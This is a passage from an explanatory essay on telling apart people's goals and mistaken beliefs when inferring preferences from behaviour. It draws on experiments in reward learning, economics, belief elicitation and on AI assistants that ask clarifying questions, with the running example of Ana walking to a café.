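caution = (d_stable + 125 − d_slippery) / 2

Here d_stable and d_slippery are the average distances from the participant's routes to the best routes on stable and slippery ground. The constant 125 is the distance between a straight route and one that follows the edge of the map. A high score means the participant planned as though the ground were slippery.

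They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the instruction's effect on feedback went through participants' understanding of the ground, as measured by the second slip rating for the route beside the holes. The indirect effect is the instruction's effect on the rating (a) multiplied by the change in caution that goes with each unit of the rating (b). The direct effect is the rest. The table gives the safe instruction's effects relative to the dangerous one, with ratings and caution in standard deviations.

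| | Grassy scenery | Icy scenery |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on slip rating (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Caution per unit of slip rating (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (a × b) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The last effect and the indirect one add up to about one standard deviation in both settings. This total is the most secure result, because the experimenters assigned the instructions at random and told everyone to pursue the same goal. A machine that assumed everyone understood the ground would probably attribute the difference to one group caring more about falls or less about long walks.

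The direct effects show that the slip rating accounts for only part of the change, about 56% with grass and 33% with ice. The rest may also come from beliefs, since a single answer on a five-point scale is a crude measure of what someone thinks about a whole map. Or it may come from compliance. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground without telling anyone which route to choose, but the descriptions began with "Relax" and "BE CAREFUL!", which come close to advice. Some of the indirect effect could be compliance too, because someone who has just read that the edges are dangerous may repeat this in the rating without believing it. Paying participants according to whether Elfie would have reached the cookie would have given them a reason to act on their own beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues also mention that planning may have felt harder on dangerous ground, but they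 didn't test this.

The split between direct and indirect effects is less certain than the total effect because the slip ratings were not randomized. A cautious person might both expect more slips and choose longer routes, even if neither causes the other. The analysis adjusts for participants' ratings and routes from before the instructions, which should remove much of this problem. It can't adjust for how carefully each person read the instructions, and careful readers would probably change both their ratings and their routes.

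Shaheen and colleagues found no evidence that the result depended on the type of feedback or the scenery. But the interval for the difference between the two indirect effects runs from −0.641 to 0.102, so the scenery could still matter a good deal. Nearly all the participants came from Arizona State University, and their average age was 20. They had held their beliefs about Elfie's world for only a few minutes. Someone who has avoided a real canal path for years may be much harder to persuade that it is safe.

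### Doubts about the driver

People who judge a machine's behaviour also have beliefs about how capable the machine is. Suppose someone watches two videos of a self-driving car and prefers the slower, more careful drive. She may value safety more than time, or she may like fast driving but doubt that this car can manage it. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues propose a model of preferences that allows for such doubts. The model scores each video by adding up the values of the car's actions, where each action's value depends on what she thinks the car will do afterwards. It then applies the softmax rule to the two scores. A road along a cliff can be the best route if the car drives very well but a terrible one if it drives badly, so her preference depends on how well she thinks it drives.

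To test whether such beliefs affect preferences, Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned people to watch a video of the car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, where one clip in each pair was faster and left less room for error. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the careful clips than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we repeatedly picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash would be the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious.

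Neither group differed reliably from the people who had watched no video, so the study can't show which video had the effect. Only 146 of the 259 participants passed the quality checks, and the final groups had 46 people each. Dandekar and colleagues also used only answers given with extremely high confidence, so if a video changed how confident people felt, it could also have changed which answers counted.

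A crash video might also change what people want, since seeing a crash could make anyone more anxious about safety. As evidence that it changed beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and GPT-4 rated their answers as less favourable to the car after the crash video. That supports their interpretation, although an anxious person would probably also list more safety skills.

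In a simulation where the true goal was known, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often an agent moved at random and how often the person judging it thought it did. When the agent never moved at random, it earned an average of 7.92 after training on the judgements of a judge who knew this, and 3.47 with a judge who thought half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, it earned −7.36 with a judge who knew this and −8.45 with one who expected none. But when one move in ten was random, the agent earned more with a judge who expected none (3.11) than with one who was right (1.47).

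Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people the agent's actual behaviour before asking for their preferences. They warn that someone could use the same method to manipulate people by hiding the agent's failures, so the examples should be representative. An observer should also use representative examples, because if the observer replaces one false belief with another, the person's next choice will be just as misleading.

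### Taste and money in the choice of a degree

Economists run information experiments to find out how much people's choices depend on their beliefs. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) describes the usual steps. Researchers measure what people believe, randomly assign them different information, measure their beliefs again and record what they do.

A student who chooses economics over humanities may enjoy economics or expect it to pay well. Students who like a subject may also expect to earn more from it, so the two reasons are hard to tell apart by simply comparing students. Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, tried to separate them by comparing each student's answers before and after the student saw figures on what graduates actually earned. Both times, the 488 New York University students in the analysis estimated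 what they would earn at various ages with each type of degree and how likely they were to complete it.

Many of them had been badly wrong. They overestimated the earnings of women with economics or business degrees by 31% on average. After seeing the figures, they lowered their own expected earnings in those subjects by an average of 12%.

In simplified form, a student's relative odds of completing a degree in subject k instead of humanities satisfy

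log odds = β · (difference in log expected earnings) + (difference in taste) + error

If her tastes don't change in the few minutes between her answers, they cancel when we subtract the first equation from the second:

change in log odds = β · (change in the difference in log expected earnings) + (change in error)

In a comparison between students before they saw the figures, β was about 1.6, meaning that a student who expected to earn 1% more in a subject, relative to humanities, gave about 1.6% higher odds of choosing it. Comparing the same students before and after gave only 0.15, which is not reliably different from zero (p = 0.144). Leaving out students' largest revisions raised it to 0.275, still far below 1.6. Wiswall and Zafar conclude that most of the apparent effect of money reflected taste. In their full model, differences in expected earnings raised the average odds of choosing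 economics or business over humanities from 1 to only 1.04, while differences in taste later lowered them by 0.27.

"Taste" here includes everything else that stayed the same between the two answers. For instance, a third-year student might regret choosing humanities but find it too late to switch. This may be why first- and second-year students responded more strongly to the figures, with a β of 0.26. If someone receives new information and doesn't change their choice, an observer should therefore ask whether switching would be too hard before concluding that the person prefers the original choice.

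Wiswall and Zafar also considered whether the figures might have changed more than beliefs about earnings. Seeing them could have made students care more about money, or changed their ideas about what the jobs are like. They measured beliefs about ability, working hours and marriage, but couldn't cover every possibility. They thought students were unlikely to have changed their answers just to please the researchers, because the survey was anonymous and online. In a follow-up survey almost two years later, 115 students gave answers closer to those they had given after seeing the figures than to their original ones, which would be surprising if they had only been trying to please the researchers. The main results, though, concern what students said they would probably study, not what they went on to study.

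### Prejudice or a mistaken belief

An employer who offers one group lower wages may dislike its members or believe that they work less well. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, show that false beliefs create the same confound here as in Ana's case. Suppose an employer judges applicants by combining a test score, s, with the average ability that the employer believes their group has, μ:

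estimated ability = 0.8 · s + 0.2 · μ

The employer hires anyone whose estimated ability reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 6 and the employer believes the group's average is 3, its members need a test score of 6.75. They need the same score if the employer believes their average is 5 but sets a threshold of 6.4 out of dislike for the group. Bohren and colleagues use the term "isodiscrimination curve" for all the pairs of beliefs and thresholds that lead to the same required score. If the true average is 4.5 and a researcher assumes that the employer knows it, the researcher will infer a threshold of 6.3, which will make an employer with no dislike for the group look prejudiced.

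This assumption is common. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination from ten leading economics journals. Of these, 65 discussed whether the discrimination came from taste or from beliefs, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

In their own experiment, 589 people answered 50 maths questions, and 577 others acted as employers. Each employer saw 20 profiles with details such as age, gender and nationality, and stated the highest wage they would pay each worker. Employers earned one cent for every question a worker they hired answered correctly, minus the wage. Afterwards they estimated each group's average score. The table shows the wage gaps in cents and the score gaps in questions.

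| | Indian minus American workers | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| Wage offers | 2.14 | 1.05 |
| Actual scores | −0.65 | 3.32 |
| Scores employers believed | 2.72 | 1.89 |

Employers made lower offers to Americans than to Indian workers, although the Americans scored slightly higher. The employers believed that Indian workers did much better, and the gap in their offers was 0.58 smaller than that belief would justify. If anything, this suggests a slight prejudice against Indian workers. A researcher who assumed that employers knew the actual scores would instead conclude that they were prejudiced against Americans. The same researcher would find a prejudice of 2.27 against men, which shrinks to 0.84 after allowing for what employers believed.

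Bohren and colleagues then told employers the actual average scores and asked them to make offers to ten more workers. The advantage for Indian workers halved, from 2.14 to 1.07, while the advantage for men grew from 1.05 to 1.69. Both changes are what one would expect from correcting the employers' mistakes.

The remaining 1.07 is harder to interpret. If employers fully accepted the figures, they were favouring Indian workers by about 1.07 + 0.65 = 1.72 for reasons other than performance. If they had the slight prejudice against Indian workers that their earlier answers suggested, they must still have believed that Indian workers scored about 1.65 higher, so the figures had moved their belief only about a third of the way to the truth. Both calculations assume that offers rise one for one with believed scores. The same offers therefore fit a preference for or against Indian workers, depending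 on how far employers believed the figures, and Bohren and colleagues did not measure employers' beliefs again.

### When the information doesn't work as intended

Ana may also respond to the news about the juice in ways that the simple calculation leaves out. The table shows how three of these responses affect the evidence.

| Assumption | If she stops for tea, ratio for the mistake hypothesis | If she walks on, ratio for the goal hypothesis |
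|---|---|---|
| She believes the news completely | 148 | 148 |
| She thinks the informant is right nine times in ten | 66 | 2 |
| One person in ten does what the informant seems to want | 9 | 148 |
| One coffee lover in ten decides to try juice after all | 134 | 9 |

In the third row, people who want to please the informant stop for tea even if they would rather have juice. This weakens the evidence from stopping, but someone who walks on was clearly not trying to please. The observer can reduce the problem by making it harder to guess what the informant wants, for example by giving everyone true information that differs only in its content. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) describes an example by Roth, Settele and Wohlfart, who told people how much unemployment had risen in the Great Recession. Some saw the figure from one official survey, and others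 saw a slightly different figure from another. If the far café alternates between coffee and juice, the observer could tell some people what it had yesterday and others what it had the day before. Both groups would hear from the same informant, so a general wish to please would affect them more alike.

A change of goal is harder to handle, because the method relies on the goal staying the same. Ana might decide that juice sounds refreshing now that she can't have coffee. The observer would then learn what she wants after hearing the news, which is useful for helping her, but would be wrong about why she first set out.

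Sometimes a goal only appears to change because the observer has described it too narrowly. Sreedharan and Mechergui (2024), in *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch*, argue that people choose a reward function for a robot according to what they think it can do. Someone who thinks a robot can't jump onto a table may see no need to penalise that. If she learns that it can, she may add a penalty, although she never wanted it on the table. They prove that in some cases no single reward function gives the person what she wants both in the world as she imagines it and in the world as it is. But her underlying expectations about which states the robot should reach or avoid can stay the same. An observer who wrote Ana's goal as "reach the far café" would think she had abandoned it when she stopped for tea. If the observer had written "drink coffee", the goal would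 be the same before and after.

Distrust of the informant weakens the evidence mainly when Ana walks on. If she wants coffee and thinks the informant is right nine times in ten, the news only lowers her probability of finding it from 0.9 to 0.5. The walk is then worth 4, the same as tea, so she is as likely to go as to stay. Bohren and colleagues suggest that if information fails to change an employer's behaviour, the mistaken belief may be hiding a dislike for the group. That inference is safe only if the employer trusts the information. An observer who sees Ana walk on after hearing about the juice should likewise check whether she believed the news, most simply by asking her what she now expects to find.

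## Asking the person directly

Suppose the observer catches up with Ana after she has passed the near café and asks what she expects the far one to sell today. She says coffee. If she believes that, the observer can also infer what she wants, because she has just given up tea at the near café. Someone who expects coffee and wants juice would rarely do that, so the odds are now about 55 to 1 that she wants coffee. The far café has only juice, so she is making a mistake.

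Asking about her goal works the same way. If she says that she wants coffee, the observer can infer from her walk that she expects to find it. One answer can reveal both her belief and her goal only because the observer has seen her walk. Before she set out, all four pairs of belief and goal were equally likely, so hearing that she expected coffee would have left her two possible goals equally likely.

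### How much a question can reveal

Before asking a question, an observer can calculate how much the answer should reduce their uncertainty on average. This is the question's expected information gain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The sum is over the hypotheses, and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, two with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have 0.47 bits, and a single certain one has 0. The expected information gain is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

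gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) · H(after that answer)

If the observer considers the mistake hypothesis and the goal hypothesis equally likely, they start with 1 bit of uncertainty. Asking Ana where she is going provides no information, because she will name the far café under either hypothesis. Suppose the observer instead asks what she expects the far café to sell, and people report their expectations accurately 90% of the time. Either answer makes one hypothesis nine times as likely as the other, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the question provides about 0.53 bits of information. The table compares other questions under the same assumption.

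| Question | Mistake hypothesis | Goal hypothesis | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are you going? | the far café | the far café | 0 bits |
| Will the far café have what you want? | yes | yes | 0 bits |
| What do you expect it to sell today? | coffee | juice | 0.53 bits |
| What do you want to drink? | coffee | juice | 0.53 bits |
| If it had only juice, would you still go? | no | yes | 0.53 bits |

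Asking Ana about her belief, her goal or what she would do if the café had only juice is equally informative, but the questions can fail in different ways. Suppose Ana is going to the café to meet a friend. If the observer asks what the café sells or what she wants to drink, she may say coffee, and the observer will wrongly call her back. If the observer asks whether she would still go if there were only juice, she will say yes, which is all a helper needs to know. But that question requires her to predict her own behaviour, and it hints that the café has no coffee.

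Asking about both the belief and the goal gains about 0.74 bits if the errors in the two answers are independent. The second question adds only 0.21 bits, because its answer mostly confirms the first answer.

Asking the person for the probability they assign to a belief can also help with the confound of strength. Walks like Ana's show only that probability times utility is about 9, so an answer of 0.9 points to the ordinary taste and an answer of 0.6 points to the craving. Asking which drink she wants would not separate these two cases.

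A question can be informative without being useful. Calling Ana back leaves her 5 better off if she is mistaken and 5 worse off if she wants juice. At even odds, an observer who calls her back only if she says she expects coffee makes her 0.45 × 5 − 0.05 × 5 = 2 better off on average, so the question is worth asking if it bothers her by less than 2. If the odds start at nine to one for the goal hypothesis, the observer still gains 0.21 bits on average by asking. But hearing "coffee" only brings the odds to even, where calling her back has no expected benefit. Neither answer gives the observer a reason to call her back, so an observer who can do nothing else to help has no reason to ask.

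### The case for asking in economics

Economists who infer what people want from their choices usually assume rational expectations. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that this has led to a crisis of credibility, because researchers can rarely defend the beliefs they assume. A student can hardly know the true probabilities of what a degree will be worth when the labour economists who study the question disagree. Assuming the wrong beliefs can seriously mislead researchers. If students ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, a researcher who assumes that they allow for it may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

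Manski illustrates the problem with the proposer's offer in the ultimatum game. Proposers often offer half, and many experimenters have taken this as evidence that people like fairness. The table applies Manski's example to $10. A selfish proposer cares only about their own payoff, and a fair one cares equally about both players' payoffs.

| What the proposer believes about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
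|---|---|---|
| It rises from 1/2 to 1 as the offer rises from $0 to $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
| It rises from 0 to 1 as the offer rises from $0 to $5 | $5 | $5 |
| It rises from 0 to 1 as the offer rises from $0 to $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six types offer $5, so the offer alone doesn't show whether a proposer is fair. Asking what the proposer believes would settle this in the top and bottom rows, but it wouldn't help in the middle row, where both kinds of proposer make the same offer. Learning a person's belief reveals their goal only if the rival goals would lead someone with that belief to act differently, as they would in the case of Ana's walk.

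Manski therefore recommends asking people for their beliefs as probabilities and combining the answers with data on their choices. Surveys have increasingly done this since the early 1990s, asking about job loss, crime, income and length of life. In a later paper, *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, Manski describes how economists have gradually become less reluctant to collect such data.

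### When answers and actions disagree

A reported belief helps explain an action only if the person acted on it. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker tested this in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008), using 14 two-player games in which each player had three possible actions. Participants chose their actions and also stated how likely they thought each of their opponent's actions was. In almost half the games, on average, they did not choose the best action given their stated beliefs. Their stated beliefs also reflected deeper strategic thinking than their actions did. If someone thinks harder when asked for a belief than when choosing an action, the belief they report may not have influenced the action.

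Other experiments find better agreement. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list seven studies in which people acted on their stated beliefs between 52% and 89% of the time. The highest figure comes from games with two actions, where choosing at random would match the stated belief half the time.

Wolff and Folli's explanation is that people often have no single probability in mind. They give the example of someone who bets on their football team at 60:40, then remembers on the way home that a top scorer is injured and puts the chance of winning at a third. In their model, a person has a range of possible probabilities and draws one each time they need a probability. The action and the answer use separate draws, so they can be inconsistent even if the person is honest and has learned nothing in between.

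To test this, they asked 55 people to choose one of four boxes and offered €7 for avoiding the box that a randomly chosen earlier participant had picked. People's choices were consistent with their stated beliefs about 68% of the time. To the researchers' surprise, showing people more of the earlier choices did not raise this figure. Their model can explain this, because information that contradicts a person's first idea can make them less sure. In another experiment, people often gave a different answer when asked for the same belief again after a seven-second pause.

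Ana might be like this too. Suppose that each time she thinks about the far café, her probability of coffee could be anything from 0.4 to 1, with all values equally likely. She wants coffee, which is worth 10 to her, so if she never slips, she sets out whenever the probability she draws is above 0.5. If the observer then asks her how likely coffee is, she will give a probability below 0.5 one time in six, and the observer might wrongly conclude that she is going for juice. Asking twice would help, because two very different answers would show that her belief is unsteady.

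Less reliable answers are much less informative. If people answer correctly three times in four instead of nine times in ten, the expected information gain from asking about Ana's belief falls from 0.53 bits to 0.19.

### Paying for accuracy

Experimenters often pay people for accurate reports, so that careless or dishonest ones tend to earn less. A scoring rule sets the payment based on the report and what happens. The rule is proper if people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe.

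One popular example, the binarized scoring rule, pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. If Ana reports a probability q that the far café has coffee, her chance of winning is

1 − (1 − q)² if it has coffee

1 − q² if it does not

The table shows her chances if she believes that the probability is 0.9.

| Ana reports | Chance of winning if coffee | Chance of winning if juice | Overall chance by her estimate |
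|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 99% | 27% |

She has the best overall chance of winning the prize if she reports truthfully, and a report that is wrong by d lowers that chance by d². Because the rule rewards her with a chance at the prize rather than an amount of money, it should work both for people who dislike risk and for those who enjoy it. It still assumes that the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the café has coffee, which is the kind of assumption behind Karni and Safra's impossibility result.

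Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people tell the truth under this rule. They told students the probability that a computer had selected a red urn, such as eight in ten, and then asked them to report that probability. All the students read that honest reporting gave them the best chance of winning $8. In a group of about 60 who also saw exactly how each report would affect their chances, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% in a group that did not see this.

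Many of the false reports were closer to 50% than the truth was. When the true probability was not 50%, students who saw the figures moved their reports towards the centre 28% of the time, compared with 6% for those who did not. Several explained that a report of 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. If the true probability of red is 80%, reporting 70% raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue, and lowers it from 96% to 91% if it is red. The overall chance of winning falls by one percentage point, a small loss for someone who wants to avoid a bad outcome. Students who could use a calculator to work out the overall chance still made false reports 32.5% of the time, though no longer mainly towards the centre.

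This bias can make a difference in belief look like a difference in taste. If Ana has an ordinary taste for coffee and a belief of 0.9 but reports 0.6, an observer who divides 9 by her report will infer that she craves it. Danz and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated a well-known experiment in which men chose to enter a competition more often than women. Men reported more confidence in their performance when participants did not see the payment figures, and this helped to explain the gap. The difference in reported confidence disappeared when participants saw the figures, although men still competed more. A researcher who had only the reports from participants who saw the figures might well conclude that men simply like competing more.

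*Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers. Their 2022 paper notes that paid reports are still generally better than unpaid ones, so this isn't a case against paying people. The evidence does suggest telling people that honesty pays and giving the detailed figures only if they ask.

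### Combining words with actions

An observer can use Bayes' rule to combine what people say with what they do. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, did this for a simulated person and a robot who work together to reach one of four gems, some behind locked doors. The person might ask the robot to unlock the blue door. For a goal g, an instruction u and a series of actions a, the model calculates

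P(g | u, a) ∝ P(g) · P(u | plan for g) · P(a | plan for g)

It works out the best plan for each gem and picks out the steps in which the robot must help. It then uses the language model GPT-3 to estimate how likely a person asking for those steps would be to give that instruction.

Ying and colleagues showed 20 such scenes to 120 people, half of whom also saw the instruction. The table shows the average probability people gave to the right gem.

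| | At the start | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Without the instruction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

The model's estimates were very close to people's judgements when both had the instruction (a correlation of 0.965). The instruction helped most at the start, but it seldom identified the goal, since two gems might lie behind the same blue door. By the end, the actions alone had revealed almost as much as the actions and the instruction together.

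Everyone in these scenes knows where things are. In real life, an instruction can come from a false belief, as when the programmer in the BASIS example asks to reinstall a package. An observer who treats such a request as a plain statement of the goal makes the same error as one who assumes Ana knows what the café sells.

Ying and colleagues have also modelled how people judge statements about someone else's beliefs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) still assumed that the person being watched knew everything about the scene. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) dropped that assumption. Its model, LaBToM, rates sentences such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty" based on how a player searches boxes for the keys to a locked gem.

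LaBToM uses a language model to translate each sentence about a player's beliefs into a formula about probabilities. For example, a player "believes" something if they give it a probability of at least 0.75. The threshold is 0.20 for thinking it "might" be true and 0.95 for thinking it "must" be true. Ying and colleagues chose these thresholds to fit people's ratings. LaBToM then uses inverse planning to infer the player's goal and beliefs from what they see and do, and rates each sentence by how well it fits them.

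The researchers made 20 scenes. They asked 42 people to write sentences about the player's beliefs, and about 200 others to rate some of those sentences. In one scene the player first walks away from box 3, and people thought it fairly likely that the player believed it was empty. When the player then finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3, people became less sure. They lowered their ratings less for the claim that the player had believed this at the start, since the player might have thought that box 3 could hold a key but that box 2 was more likely to.

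LaBToM's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76. A version that assumed the player's beliefs were always true reached 0.10. GPT-4o reached 0.52 at best, even with a detailed description of the scene and examples of people's ratings. Newer models have done much better on other tests of belief, though.

The sentences in this experiment came from observers. To interpret Ana's own words, an observer would need to know how she chooses them, and people may use "might" differently when they describe their own beliefs. If the same thresholds applied, "I believe they have coffee" would mean a probability of at least 0.75. Since this probability times the value of coffee to her is 9, coffee would be worth at most 12 to her, which excludes the craving. "They might have coffee" would fit either the craving or the ordinary taste.

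### Assistants that ask questions

AI assistants increasingly ask users a question or two before they answer. Recent studies mostly test questions about what the user wants. For the programmer with the missing module, an assistant might ask which version of the package to install. It would be better to ask which Python environment the program is running in, because the answer could reveal the programmer's mistake.

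Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured what an agent's questions gain and what they cost. They tested eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks, with simulated users who gave many of their preferences and requirements only when asked. The study doesn't test whether a question can uncover a user's false belief. Each question cost between 1 and 3 units of attention:

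cost = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

Reading effort and avoidability are each scored from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. A language model assigned the scores, and Zhang and colleagues checked them against the judgments of two human annotators who compared pairs of conversations. When two conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one scored as more burdensome more tiring in 75% of the cases where they saw a difference. Pointless questions seemed to cause most of the annoyance, while the length of the questions mattered little.

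Agents with no limit on questions asked an average of 2.84 per task, which raised their score by about 14 points out of 100 compared with never asking. The table shows the results with a limit.

| Most questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Share of the benefit of asking that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

The first question therefore helped far more than later ones. Some models also chose their questions much better than others. On telephone support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

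Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule close to the calculation for Ana, in which the agent asks only if the estimated information gain is high enough to justify the cost. It didn't reduce the attention cost and slightly lowered the score. In a follow-up, three models also chose less valuable questions with the rule than without it under the same limit. The calculation is only as accurate as the agent's estimates of what the user might say, and an answer can be informative about the user without changing what the agent should do. Checking each question against a record of what the user had already said worked better, reducing the attention cost by a further 13% with little loss in the score.

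An assistant's questions also affect how carefully people check its answers. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of every three of the assistant's answers broke a requirement that the person had been given in writing. For instance, it might recommend a lock that the person could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would arrive after the deadline.

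| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People whose assistant asked questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also accepted more of its answers, and some of this makes sense because the answers fitted their preferences better. But a better fit can't justify accepting an answer that broke a requirement. People were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60%) than in another part (43%), so being asked apparently reassured them about more than the question covered.

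An assistant that asks only about the user's goal may carry out a plan based on the user's mistaken belief. The user may then check the result less carefully because the assistant seemed to understand. Zheng and colleagues did not test this, since the errors in their study were the assistant's own.

### Self-knowledge, planted beliefs and strategic answers

The observer can ask Ana what she expects the café to sell, rather than why she set out, and use her walk to infer the rest. She can answer without understanding her reasons. This matters because people may not know why they act, an objection to asking that gets some support from the mismatch between stated beliefs and play. It also helps to ask about her goal and compare the answers. If she says that she expects coffee and wants juice, one of the answers is probably wrong, because someone with that belief and that goal would almost never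 have walked past the tea. If the two answers are independent and each is right 90% of the time, they would conflict like this 18% of the time, and the conflict would leave the odds unchanged. If she has no definite probability in mind, the observer can let her give a range, as Manski suggests.

The question may also change the belief it is meant to measure, as may have happened in Gong and Zhang's coffee-robot study. Rutstrom and Wilcox, in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, found that asking players what they expected could change how they played a repeated game, but only in the early rounds and only for players whose payoffs were very unequal. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects on later play. The risk therefore seems real but limited, and the observer can avoid part of it by asking after Ana has set out, because the question can't affect the part of the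 walk she has already taken.

The wording of a question can alter the person's answer. Suppose the observer asks, "They have juice today, don't they?", and one in five of the people who would have said coffee takes the hint and says juice. An answer of juice then favours the goal hypothesis by a factor of only about 3, instead of 9. An open question about what the café sells avoids the hint.

People may also lie when they have something to gain. Ana has no reason to lie to a helper who will call her back only if she is mistaken, because a true answer gets her the drink she would prefer. An employer who offers lower wages to a group they dislike has a good reason to claim that its members work less well. Paying for accuracy penalizes a false claim only slightly. Under the binarized scoring rule, someone who thinks a statement is 50% likely but reports 90% lowers their chance of winning by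 16 percentage points, which is worth $1.28 if the prize is $8. An employer with a reputation to protect would gladly pay that. A stronger check is to tell the employer the true scores, confirm that they accept them, and see whether the lower offers continue.
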